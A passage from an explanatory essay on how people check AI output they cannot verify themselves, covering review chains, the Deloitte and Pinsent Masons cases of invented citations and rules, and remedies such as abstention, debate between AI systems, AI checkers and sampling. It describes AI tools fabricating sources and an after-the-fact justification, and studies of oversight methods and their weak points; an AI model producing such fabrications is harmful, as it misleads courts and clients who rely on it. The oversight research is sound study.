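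900 / (900 + 12.5) = 98.6%

of the reports it receives are right.

If none of the approvers can tell right reports from wrong ones, the share of approved reports that are right stays at 90 per cent, whether they approve everything or reject some at random. The client expects about one report in 73 to be wrong, but one in ten is.

In Goldman's terms, the client imagines that each approver doubles the odds that a report is right, but each approver actually leaves the odds unchanged.

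| What the approvers do | Approved reports that are right |
|---|---|
| None can tell right from wrong | 90.0% |
| One stops half the wrong reports, and the others approve everything | 94.7% |
| Each can stop half the wrong reports, but it is the same half | 94.7% |
| Each stops half of the wrong reports that remain | 98.6% |

The situation in the third row is probably common. Three managers with similar jobs may all be able to catch a wrong delivery date but not a wrong statement of law. Once one of them has read the report, more readers like them don't make errors any more likely to be caught.

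Approvers can also affect one another's effort. Someone who knows that two more people will read a report has a reason to read it quickly, and so does the last person if two colleagues have already approved it. A company that adds an approver to be safe may therefore get less checking from the existing ones.

### How often staff skip the check

Many employees say they have done roughly what the procurement manager did. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 66 per cent said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, 56 per cent had made mistakes in their work because of AI, and 57 per cent had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

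The last figure matters most for the people further along the chain. A manager who doesn't know that a draft came from an AI system can't ask whether anyone has tested the system on this kind of question.

These figures don't show how often people skipped a check or what was at stake. Someone who sends an email rewritten by an AI system without much thought takes little risk. Some employees may also have had good evidence that their system was reliable. The survey is from the winter of 2024 to 2025, and habits may have changed.

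### Artificial certainty

Uncertainty can also disappear when experts show an AI system's output to people who lack their training. Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, call the result "artificial certainty", the illusion that we can know now how a complex and uncertain future will turn out.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes research comparing two regional planning organisations in the western United States, referred to as Ocean and Mountain. It reports that the research drew on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Both organisations used UrbanSim, an AI-powered simulation that predicts the effects of a policy on individual plots of land 20 years ahead, including where people will live, how much traffic there will be and what land will cost.

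Ocean's planners used 3D graphics to show the public as much detail as they could, and emphasised how sophisticated the computing was. Their audiences came to treat the predictions as reality and stopped seeing any need for a planner to interpret them. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts with less detail, kept discussions of what the region wanted separate from the modelling, and treated the software as less important than their own judgment. Their audiences still saw the difference between the model and the future, and still relied on the planners to explain it.

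UrbanSim's most speculative scenarios looked as polished as its more reliable predictions. A planner who worked with the model every day might know which was which, but a city councillor looking at a 3D street had no way to tell. At Ocean, the doubts were lost when people who knew the work's weak points passed it to people who didn't. The planners at Mountain took care to keep the doubts in.

The research compares only two organisations, which may have differed in other ways. It also measures whether planners kept their authority, not whether they made good plans. Nobody will know for years which organisation's predictions were more accurate. Planners have an interest in being needed, and showing the public less detail makes their work harder to challenge. A resident might reasonably want to see the prediction for her own street along with a plain statement of how unreliable it is.

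### Three hospital departments

Readers also can't tell from a signature how much thought went into it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. One department diagnosed lung cancer, another diagnosed breast cancer, and the third assessed the age of children's bones. The radiologists' AI tools are now old and, unlike today's chatbots, gave no explanations, so the study is mainly useful as evidence about the people who used them.

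In all three departments, the tool's result often conflicted with the radiologist's first opinion. The lung cancer radiologists regularly questioned the result, worked out how it related to what they had seen, and took it into account in their final diagnosis. The radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the tool or accepted its result without much reflection.

All of these radiologists were experts, so a lack of medical knowledge can't easily explain the difference. Questioning the tool took considerable effort from people who were already overworked, and only one department did so consistently.

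A doctor who ordered a scan would receive a signed report from any of the three departments. She was getting only the radiologist's opinion when the radiologist ignored the AI tool, and only the tool's when the radiologist simply accepted its result. If the hospital had told her that a radiologist and an AI system examined every scan, she might have thought she was getting two opinions. Lebovitz and her coauthors studied how radiologists worked, so we can't tell from their findings which department was most accurate.

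### More drafts for the same reviewers

AI also increases the amount of work that needs checking. If the procurement manager can produce a report in an hour instead of two days, her boss may have to read several times as many reports, and he reads no faster than before.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from software companies, which keep detailed records of who checked what. A programmer proposes a change to a program by submitting a "pull request", which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

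By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
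| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review rather than become lazy, and the extra work got a quick approval, an automated review or both.

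A reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong has nothing to write, so an approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody looked. But the share of changes needing a comment is unlikely to have fallen by almost half while the median pull request grew from 35 lines of code to 61.

### Why the error rates stayed flat

If careful review was preventing many serious mistakes, we would expect more of those mistakes when review declined. He and colleagues found no sign of this. The company merged 85 per cent of pull requests at the end of the period, down from 91 per cent earlier, which the researchers describe as a slight drift. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. After a developer merged AI-written code, their next pull request was no more likely to be a bug fix than a new feature.

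This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the missing reviews were useless. The merge rate measures how often people approve changes, so it would stay high if reviewers approved everything. A revert happens only if somebody notices a mistake and decides to undo the change, so revert counts leave out undiscovered mistakes and code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Reverts per developer did rise, to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the total number of pull requests rose faster.

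The flat rates are consistent with at least three explanations. Human reviewers may never have caught much, the automated reviewers may have caught the same mistakes, or the mistakes may still be there. He and colleagues can't tell these apart with their data, and say they can't rule out a loss of quality.

Flat error rates would mean even less in the procurement manager's work. Faulty software often crashes or gives a customer the wrong bill, and somebody complains. Wrong statements about contracts are rarely discovered, so a company could stop checking its contract reports and see no change in the number of known errors.

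He and colleagues studied one company, which had embraced AI and put no limit on what staff could spend on it. Research on other projects gives a mixed picture of how closely people review AI-written code:

- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, whose code is public, 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.
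- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it studied received more comments on average than those written by people, although projects merged them faster.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests slightly less often than others, but that the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between contributors. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request, including those written without AI.

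At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests received about 9 per cent more human comments than comparable ones by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers do not simply approve AI's work without checking it. The more consistent finding is that reviewers are giving each piece of work less attention, including work that people wrote themselves. If the head of operations has to read three times as many reports, he will probably read even his most careful colleague's reports less closely.

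### Workslop

In an office, much of the extra work caused by poor AI output falls on the person who receives it. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) use "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. They surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the past month, and on average they said each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

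Suppose an employee saves three hours by having an AI system write a ten-page briefing, then sends it to four colleagues who each spend an hour working out what it means. The company has lost an hour overall. If her manager judges her by how many briefings she writes, both of them will think the AI is a success.

The survey relies on people's own estimates, and recipients may have blamed AI for bad work by a human colleague. BetterUp, one of the two organisations behind it, sells coaching to employers, so it has some commercial interest in workplace problems. But software research suggests a similar pattern. A paper by He and colleagues cites a study in which AI increased the amount of code and left a shrinking group of experienced reviewers to maintain it.

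Workslop is also bad work that recipients notice. Someone who spends two hours sorting out a confusing briefing knows that something is wrong with it. If the briefing were clear and well organised but made a false legal claim on page six, the same person would read it in ten minutes and not report it in the survey.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the rules and software the department used to penalise jobseekers who didn't meet their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The resulting report, the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, is dated 4 July 2025.

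The Deloitte report credited the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she had never written, and cited an article by another academic that nobody could find. It also attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name. Paoli (2025) reported the case in Fortune after Deloitte had agreed to a partial refund.

Deloitte explained how this happened in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance released. At the end of the project, the team used AI systems to shorten a summary of a court case, and to complete the citations and put them in a standard format. It regarded both jobs as part of publishing the report. Everyone on the team had taken a course in using AI responsibly, which covered the importance of checking output against the sources. Deloitte said that staff reviewed the output and corrected some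 errors but missed others.

The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also looked at the footnotes. Three days before the date on the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of problems with the draft. The list, which the department has since released, included broken web links, stray spaces and missing page numbers, but no books that could not be found. She described the problems as formatting issues, so she may not have been looking for anything else. But a senior colleague who heard that the department had gone through the footnotes might easily have thought that somebody had looked up the sources.

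Deloitte issued the report in its own name, and the partner responsible was leaving the firm by December 2025. Most of the necessary checks needed only effort. Anyone can search a publisher's catalogue for a book or open a court order and look for paragraph 25. The draft had at least 138 footnotes, so at five minutes each, checking them all would have taken about one and a half working days. Somebody later did check the references, and the department's papers include a table marking each one as accurate or in need of review.

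The report gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and, according to a journalist's enquiry, used it to support a point that didn't match its argument. This mismatch was harder to catch than the other mistakes because confirming that the article existed wasn't enough. A checker had to read it and understand both its argument and the report's.

Only someone outside the chain, an academic who worked on welfare, noticed the errors. A journalist asked the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about them in August 2025, and the department asked Deloitte. In letters released by the department, a senior official complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI was the cause, although Deloitte had written to the finance department that it had done so. She asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587 and noted that the firm had admitted breaking its own policy on telling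 clients about its use of AI.

Deloitte gave two different accounts of its checks. In September it said its staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training. In October its chief executive apologised to the department, and Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Perhaps somebody looked at the citations, but not in the way the firm required. The client could not have told which account was true until an outsider complained.

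Deloitte has always said that the errors didn't affect its findings or recommendations. That is plausible, because the team used these AI tools after it had done the analysis. But the department had hired Deloitte for its independent judgment, and most readers could not assess the analysis themselves. The footnotes were among the few parts they could check. Deloitte's chief risk officer then oversaw a full review, which led to a corrected version in September 2025. The department published more corrections in February 2026.

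### An invented rule at Pinsent Masons

The Australian papers don't show who read what before the report went out. In a High Court judgment from London, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Judge Mullen (2026) describes almost minute by minute how three lawyers at the large law firm Pinsent Masons let an invented rule reach the court.

The case began as routine paperwork. An insolvency practitioner, who winds up failed companies, was changing firms, and the court had to appoint someone else to take over his cases. The draft order would also have released him from liability for his past work. On 20 March 2026 the court asked what power it had to release a liquidator in this way.

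A junior solicitor put the question to an AI tool that the firm was testing. The tool answered that rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules gave the court this power, and when the solicitor asked for the exact words, it produced convincing legal drafting. The real rule 12.37(5) concerns who may apply to replace an administrator. The tool added a warning below the invented text that the wording might not be exact and that the solicitor should verify it on the government's legislation website.

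The solicitor emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning the AI tool or the warning. The associate had once looked for such a power and not found one. She knew that courts had sometimes granted these releases anyway, so she thought her colleague had found something she had missed, and she didn't look up the rule.

On 30 March the solicitor sent the associate and the partner in charge a draft letter, which the AI tool had also written. The partner, who had taken the quotation at face value, replied at 1.10 pm that it looked "good to go". An hour later the associate approved it, after what she later described as a cursory review, because the partner had already checked it.

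The solicitor then asked the AI tool again what the rule said. Its replies contained more warnings, including a note that checking the text would take only a few minutes. The solicitor removed the quotation marks but left the invented text in italics after the words "which provides as follows". The letter went to the court at 2.51 pm, nine minutes after the last warning.

The judge was surprised to read about a rule he had never noticed, so he looked it up and found that it contained nothing of the kind. When the court asked for an explanation, the associate asked the solicitor where the text had come from and whether it was a summary. The solicitor said it was, and she replied that the letter should explain that it was a summary "drawn from X Y and Z". She was asking for the reasoning behind the rule, but the solicitor pasted her message into the AI tool, which filled in the placeholders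 with a justification composed after the fact. The associate approved the resulting letter without showing it to the partner, and the firm sent the court a second misleading letter to explain the first.

The judge publicly criticised the firm, the partner and the associate. He accepted that neither the partner nor the associate had meant to mislead the court. The firm had already referred the matter to the solicitors' regulator, and he left it to the regulator to decide what the junior solicitor had believed. He made no final findings of fact, because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses and he had no statement from the junior solicitor.

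### What was missing

Pinsent Masons' written policy already required a suitably qualified person to check all client work that staff produced with AI. The three solicitors were all qualified to read an insolvency rule, the rule was on a free public website, and checking it would have taken minutes. The rule therefore went unchecked mostly for lack of effort. The associate said she hadn't known that AI systems invent things, but she didn't need to know this to look up a rule that surprised her.

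The approvals were also much weaker evidence than they appeared to be, because the partner relied on the solicitor and the associate relied on both of them. In the terms of the earlier example, the two approvals each multiplied the odds by about 1. Three lawyers had seen the letter, but for the key quotation the court was relying on an AI tool whose warnings only one of them had read.

Knowledge still mattered in both cases, because it made somebody suspicious. The judge looked up the rule because he knew that chapter of the insolvency rules well enough to be surprised. An academic who knew the subject brought the Australian errors to light. Anyone could have confirmed that the rule or the books didn't exist, but a person without the relevant knowledge would have had no particular reason to suspect those references and would have had to check them all. The associate at Pinsent Masons had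 the right knowledge and was somewhat surprised, but she took this as a sign that her colleague had done better research.

These cases may give a misleading picture of which mistakes are most common. An invented book or rule is easy to prove and embarrassing to explain, so it ends up in newspapers and judgments. If the procurement manager's report says that a supplier must pay for late deliveries but a court would disagree, the error is harder for a journalist to show, and two lawyers might argue about whether it was a mistake. Failures that come from a lack of knowledge could be much more common than the known cases suggest, because finding them takes the knowledge that was missing.

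## Ways to get an answer checked when you cannot check it yourself

The procurement manager's company could have a lawyer check every AI contract review, but then the AI system would save it much less money. Most alternatives are meant to provide similar protection using less of an expert's time. Some give the manager more information for judging an answer, such as a warning from the system or a link to its source. Others test the system, or the people who review its work, without checking every answer.

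### Stated uncertainty

An AI system could tell the manager which of its answers are doubtful. But a label such as "high confidence" has the same weakness as a confident tone, because she can't tell from the label itself whether it is reliable.

Her company's lawyers can test the confidence labels by grading reviews with each label. Suppose they find that 95 of 100 reviews labelled "high confidence" are sound, but only 60 of 100 labelled "low confidence" are. The manager could then rely on the high-confidence reviews and send the others to a lawyer, without learning any law. If 78 of 100 reviews in each group were sound, the labels would not help her decide which reviews to trust, even if they seemed candid.

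*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* argues that a warning should also include what to do about it, and that the system should keep the warning when the user asks for confirmation. "Ask a lawyer whether clause 22 overrides clause 14" gives the manager a question she can take to someone, whereas a line at the foot of every review recommending legal advice doesn't help her decide which contracts need it. Even a specific warning is useless if the reader ignores it, as the junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons did.

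Warnings can also make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting mistakes. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which highlighting doubtful words, or withholding a direct answer, reduced overreliance. These measures often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could be effective.

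### Refusing to answer

A system can refuse to answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. Suppose a system would review 900 of 1,000 contracts correctly, but declines to review the 200 it is least sure about. If it would have got 60 of those wrong, it will be right on 760 of the other 800, or 95 per cent.

The total number of right answers depends on who handles the 200 refusals. A lawyer who is right 95 per cent of the time would bring the total to 950. If the manager guesses instead and is right 60 per cent of the time, the total would be 880, fewer than if the system had answered everything.

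Refusals may also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. For some people, the adviser always gave a recommendation. For the others, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the decisions, and they had read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people changed their choice to follow it.

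Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53 per cent switched if the adviser had sometimes refused, compared with 38 per cent if it had always answered. Among everyone else, the figures were 68 and 73 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts seem to have tired of weighing constant advice against their own opinions, and they reported less mental effort when the adviser sometimes refused. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted to refusals, so their reactions depended on how expert they believed they were.

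The adviser in this experiment was always right and refused at random, so the results show how people react to a system that sometimes refuses, but not whether refusals protect them from mistakes. If the advice had sometimes been wrong, the self-rated experts' greater willingness to accept it could have done harm. The manager doesn't think of herself as a legal expert, so abstention would help her only if the system refused the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Lawyers can measure that by grading some of the answers it would have given to the questions it refused.

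### Sources the reader can open

If people don't open a link to a source, it may reassure them without helping them check the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people look at supporting information. Their 162 participants, all in the United States, judged an AI system's answers to questions about three news articles on threatened species. The questions covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong.

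One group could consult the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right.

| What people could consult | Time per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | about 9% | about 74% |
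| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | about 16% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | about 2% | about 40% |

The last two columns are estimates from each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate. By these estimates, people with the AI explanation missed about 60 per cent of the wrong answers, while people with the whole article missed about a quarter.

Irons and colleagues conclude that the explanations encouraged inappropriate reliance. The explanations seem to have made people much less suspicious, but to have had little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The estimated d′, which measures this ability, was similar in all three groups, between about 1.8 and 2.0. Overall accuracy was 86 per cent with the article, 83 per cent with the paragraphs and 81 per cent with the explanation, and these differences could be due to chance.

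The kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as a study's location. When an answer combined several parts of an article, people with the whole article did better than people with the explanation. Three paragraphs can also leave out the sentence that matters, so a tool that works well for finding a payment date could work poorly for checking a contract summary.

These participants only had to compare an answer with an article written for the general public, which is much easier than deciding whether a court judgment supports a claim about clause 14.

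### Tracing each claim

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a more detailed tool, PaperTrail, for researchers who use AI to answer questions about scientific papers. It splits an answer into claims and matches each one with evidence from the papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. The list is promising because readers are bad at noticing omissions.

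In the experiment, 26 scientists and engineers from NASA edited two AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary clickable citations for the other. Their average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with citations, but they kept about the same amount of the AI's text. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the edited drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants were about equally confident in their edits with either tool, and they found PaperTrail harder to use.

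So people can become warier of an AI system and still leave its text alone. The participants were unpaid volunteers with a target of about 20 minutes per draft, and rewriting is hard work. But the amount of editing is a crude measure of checking. Someone who confirms every claim and finds no problem gets the same score as someone who checks nothing, and correcting one crucial number barely changes the score. The experiment therefore did not measure how many errors PaperTrail helped people find.

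PaperTrail also relies on AI to pick out the claims, and it can miss some. In tests of this step on two existing collections of scientific claims, it found 62 per cent of the listed claims in the first and 88 per cent in the second. Another AI model had produced the list for the first collection, so some of the claims missed there may not have been worth finding. A manager using a similar tool for contracts would need to know how often it overlooked a clause.

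Researching an AI system's answers online doesn't necessarily help either. In a second experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who did this became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not it had given them guidance on what to look for.

### Debates before a lay judge

Someone who can't assess an argument may still learn something from hearing the other side. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. In the manager's case, one system would argue that a court would enforce clause 14, and the other that it wouldn't.

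Early experiments mostly gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people, and 74 per cent after talking to a single human adviser. Debates between AIs gave no such advantage. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time after a debate and 80 per cent with a single AI adviser. The AI debaters chose less useful quotations from the text and often repeated them.

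Debate worked better with more capable models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were wrong in 12 per cent of debates and 22 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. Most wrong verdicts in debates happened because the honest side argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. With a single adviser, judges most often went wrong because they failed to draw out the evidence they needed.

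*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate, but fell slightly with a single adviser, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

### The newest results

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

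With debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. Debate therefore helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but it didn't make them reliable. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, and with so few, 57.6 per cent is hard to distinguish from the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

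Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers grouped judges and gave more weight to the more confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate did not help. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Judgments with a confidence rating of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judgments were rated that high. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field verify them.

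The style of an argument can also sway lay judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative styles moved 369 lay judges' verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

The usual comparison with a single adviser also overstates the benefit of debate. In many of these experiments the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have done no better than chance. A real system may be right much more often. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that an AI system was usually right, and used questions on which it was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants read the system's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the system was wrong, but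 not overall.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and AI together had outperformed either alone. They found that people had probably helped by knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. On factual questions, people who talked to the model longer were less likely to be right.

If the company's lawyers have found a system right on 95 per cent of similar contracts, the manager has little reason to overrule it because she preferred the opposing system's argument in a debate. The debate could still help by pointing her to something she can check, such as a claim that the supplier deleted clause 14 in a signed amendment. She needs no legal training to look for the amendment, but she might not have thought to look without the debate.

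### A second AI system as checker

A company could replace the human judge with another AI system, which would be much cheaper. Carro and colleagues found mixed results. When they did not tell the AI judges what to believe, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be chance. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped a weaker AI judge grade a stronger model's answers only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

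The larger problem is that two systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose two systems each give the wrong yes-or-no answer on 100 of the same 1,000 contracts, and the company sends a contract to a lawyer whenever the systems disagree. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 10 contracts, and they will disagree on about 180. Of the roughly 820 answers they agree on, about 10, or 1.2 per cent, will be wrong.

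If they instead share 70 of their 100 mistakes, they will disagree on only 60 contracts, and 70 of the 940 answers they agree on (7.4 per cent) will be wrong. The second pair looks more dependable because its systems agree more often, but its shared answers are wrong about six times as often. The company can tell the difference only if a lawyer grades some of the answers the systems agree on.

Using more copies of one model is unlikely to solve this. In another experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to begin with either a correct or a mistaken belief, then had groups of them discuss debates. Forcing three copies of the same model to agree reduced their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. When they didn't have to agree, a copy that was the only one right gave up its answer 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a copy that was the only one wrong.

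Groups of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge groups from 58 to 64 per cent. But the researchers also gave those judges different fictional backgrounds, so we can't tell whether the variety of models caused the improvement. The scores are low partly because the researchers gave the judges mistaken beliefs.

Users may find a second AI's approval reassuring even when it adds nothing. Irons and colleagues told the group with AI explanations that "a different AI" would check each answer. In fact, the same model produced both the answers and the checks, and the researchers had prompted it to justify the answers. It sometimes objected, but people still accepted 86.5 per cent of the answers when only about 70 per cent were right. A checker designed to look for mistakes might do much better. To find out, the company would again need answers graded by a lawyer.

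### Testing a random sample

Several of these remedies depend on lawyers grading some of the system's answers. If the lawyers pick those answers at random, they can estimate how often the system is wrong on contracts nobody has checked.

Suppose they grade 100 randomly chosen reviews and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is e, the chance of this happening is

(1 − e)^100

To find the highest error rate that would still give a 5 per cent chance of a clean sample, set this equal to 0.05:

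e = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The lawyers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. If it were any higher, they would have had less than a one in 20 chance of finding nothing wrong. Dividing 3 by the number of clean reviews gives the approximate limit. A single mistake in 100 reviews would raise it to about 4.7 per cent.

The result applies only to the group of reviews from which the lawyers drew the sample. It has several other limits:

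- **A changed system.** If the developer updates the model, or the company rewrites its instructions, the old result describes a system that the manager no longer uses.
- **New kinds of question.** If only 10 of the 100 contracts were under foreign law, ten clean reviews support a limit of only about 26 per cent for those contracts. If none were, the sample is no evidence about them at all.
- **Mistakes the lawyers miss.** If they notice only 70 per cent of the system's mistakes, a clean sample supports a limit of about 4.2 per cent, not 3.
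- **Expensive mistakes.** An error rate of 2 per cent could be tolerable if the mistakes are minor, and disastrous if they all concern the company's largest contracts.

The lawyers must also do the choosing. If staff volunteer the reviews they are proudest of, the calculation no longer works.

Sampling is expensive, but a company can spread the cost across all its contracts. At £2,000 each, the fee in the earlier example, 100 checks would cost £200,000. That would make little sense for a company with 150 contracts, which could have a lawyer check them all for £300,000. For a company with 2,000 similar contracts, the sample would cost £100 per contract.

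Afterwards the lawyers could grade a few reviews each month, but a small sample is slow to reveal a change. If they grade ten a month and the error rate rises from 3 to 10 per cent, they will go from finding a bad review about once every three months to finding about one a month, and it could take them several months to rule out bad luck. When a developer releases a new version, the company would do better to have the lawyers grade its answers on contracts they have already studied before anyone relies on it.

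### Planted errors

Grading a sample measures how often the system is wrong, but not how well a reviewer catches its mistakes. To measure that, a company can secretly add known errors to the answers she reviews. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

Suppose the manager's company plants errors in 20 contract reviews and mixes them with others its lawyers know are sound. If she rejects 14 of the 20, she has caught 70 per cent, but with so few tests her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. The company also needs to count how many sound reviews she rejects, because her ability to tell good reviews from bad depends on both rates.

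The company can use the same test to estimate how many real errors she misses. If she also finds seven real errors in the batch, and real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the batch probably contained about ten, so about three are still there.

The accuracy of that estimate depends on which errors the lawyers plant. If they plant only wrong dates, the manager may catch them all and still miss every mistake about the law. Irons and colleagues made their wrong answers by asking an AI model for plausible mistakes. One of the researchers then checked each answer and edited some so that their format and level of detail wouldn't give them away. Lawyers could do the same with contract reviews, but would need to remove every planted error before anyone signed.

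A reviewer who knows about the tests may look harder than usual. That would distort the result of a single test, but it could help if the company keeps testing. If she repeatedly misses planted legal errors, the company needs someone else to check for legal errors.

### Records of outcomes

A company can also record what happened after it relied on an answer. In the earlier example, where one bad review in ten led to a dispute, the manager would see only one such dispute in a decade. At the same rate, a company that signs 2,000 contracts a year would see about ten of these disputes each year.

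These disputes test the lawyers as well as the system. If a court refuses to enforce a liability limit that both the AI system and the lawyers thought was sound, the company learns that its graded sample was too favourable. It can learn much from this only if it recorded the type of contract, the version of the system, what the review concluded and whether the manager followed it.

A count of disputes doesn't give the error rate because many errors never cause one. In the example, these include another 90 bad reviews a year. Court cases can also take years, and the company may have replaced the system by then. Random samples give earlier and more complete evidence, so outcome records are better used to correct that evidence than to replace it.

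### Effective challenge in banks

For decades, banks have used mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and most of the managers who rely on these models couldn't rebuild them. In 2011 American banking supervisors issued guidance that asked for "effective challenge" of such models, meaning critical examination by people who could find a model's weaknesses and get them corrected.

According to that guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have a better incentive to find faults if they are separate from the people who built the model and their pay doesn't depend on approving it. They also need enough technical knowledge to understand the model, and enough authority and support from senior managers to get it changed. The bank loan consultants knew about lending but lacked influence because they couldn't overrule their AI tool.

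On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It puts more emphasis on adjusting the checks to each model's importance. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* advises banks to expect supervisors to keep asking whether a model's validators are independent enough and technically capable.

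RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that the new guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards". According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but may do so if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The guidance also leaves out the systems that the procurement manager uses. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the agencies explicitly excluded generative AI and AI agents that can carry out tasks themselves. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework for examining how banks use these systems (OCC, 2026). It has sections on testing, performance monitoring, and internal audit and independent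 challenge. The OCC wrote it for its own examiners, and it imposes no new requirements on banks.

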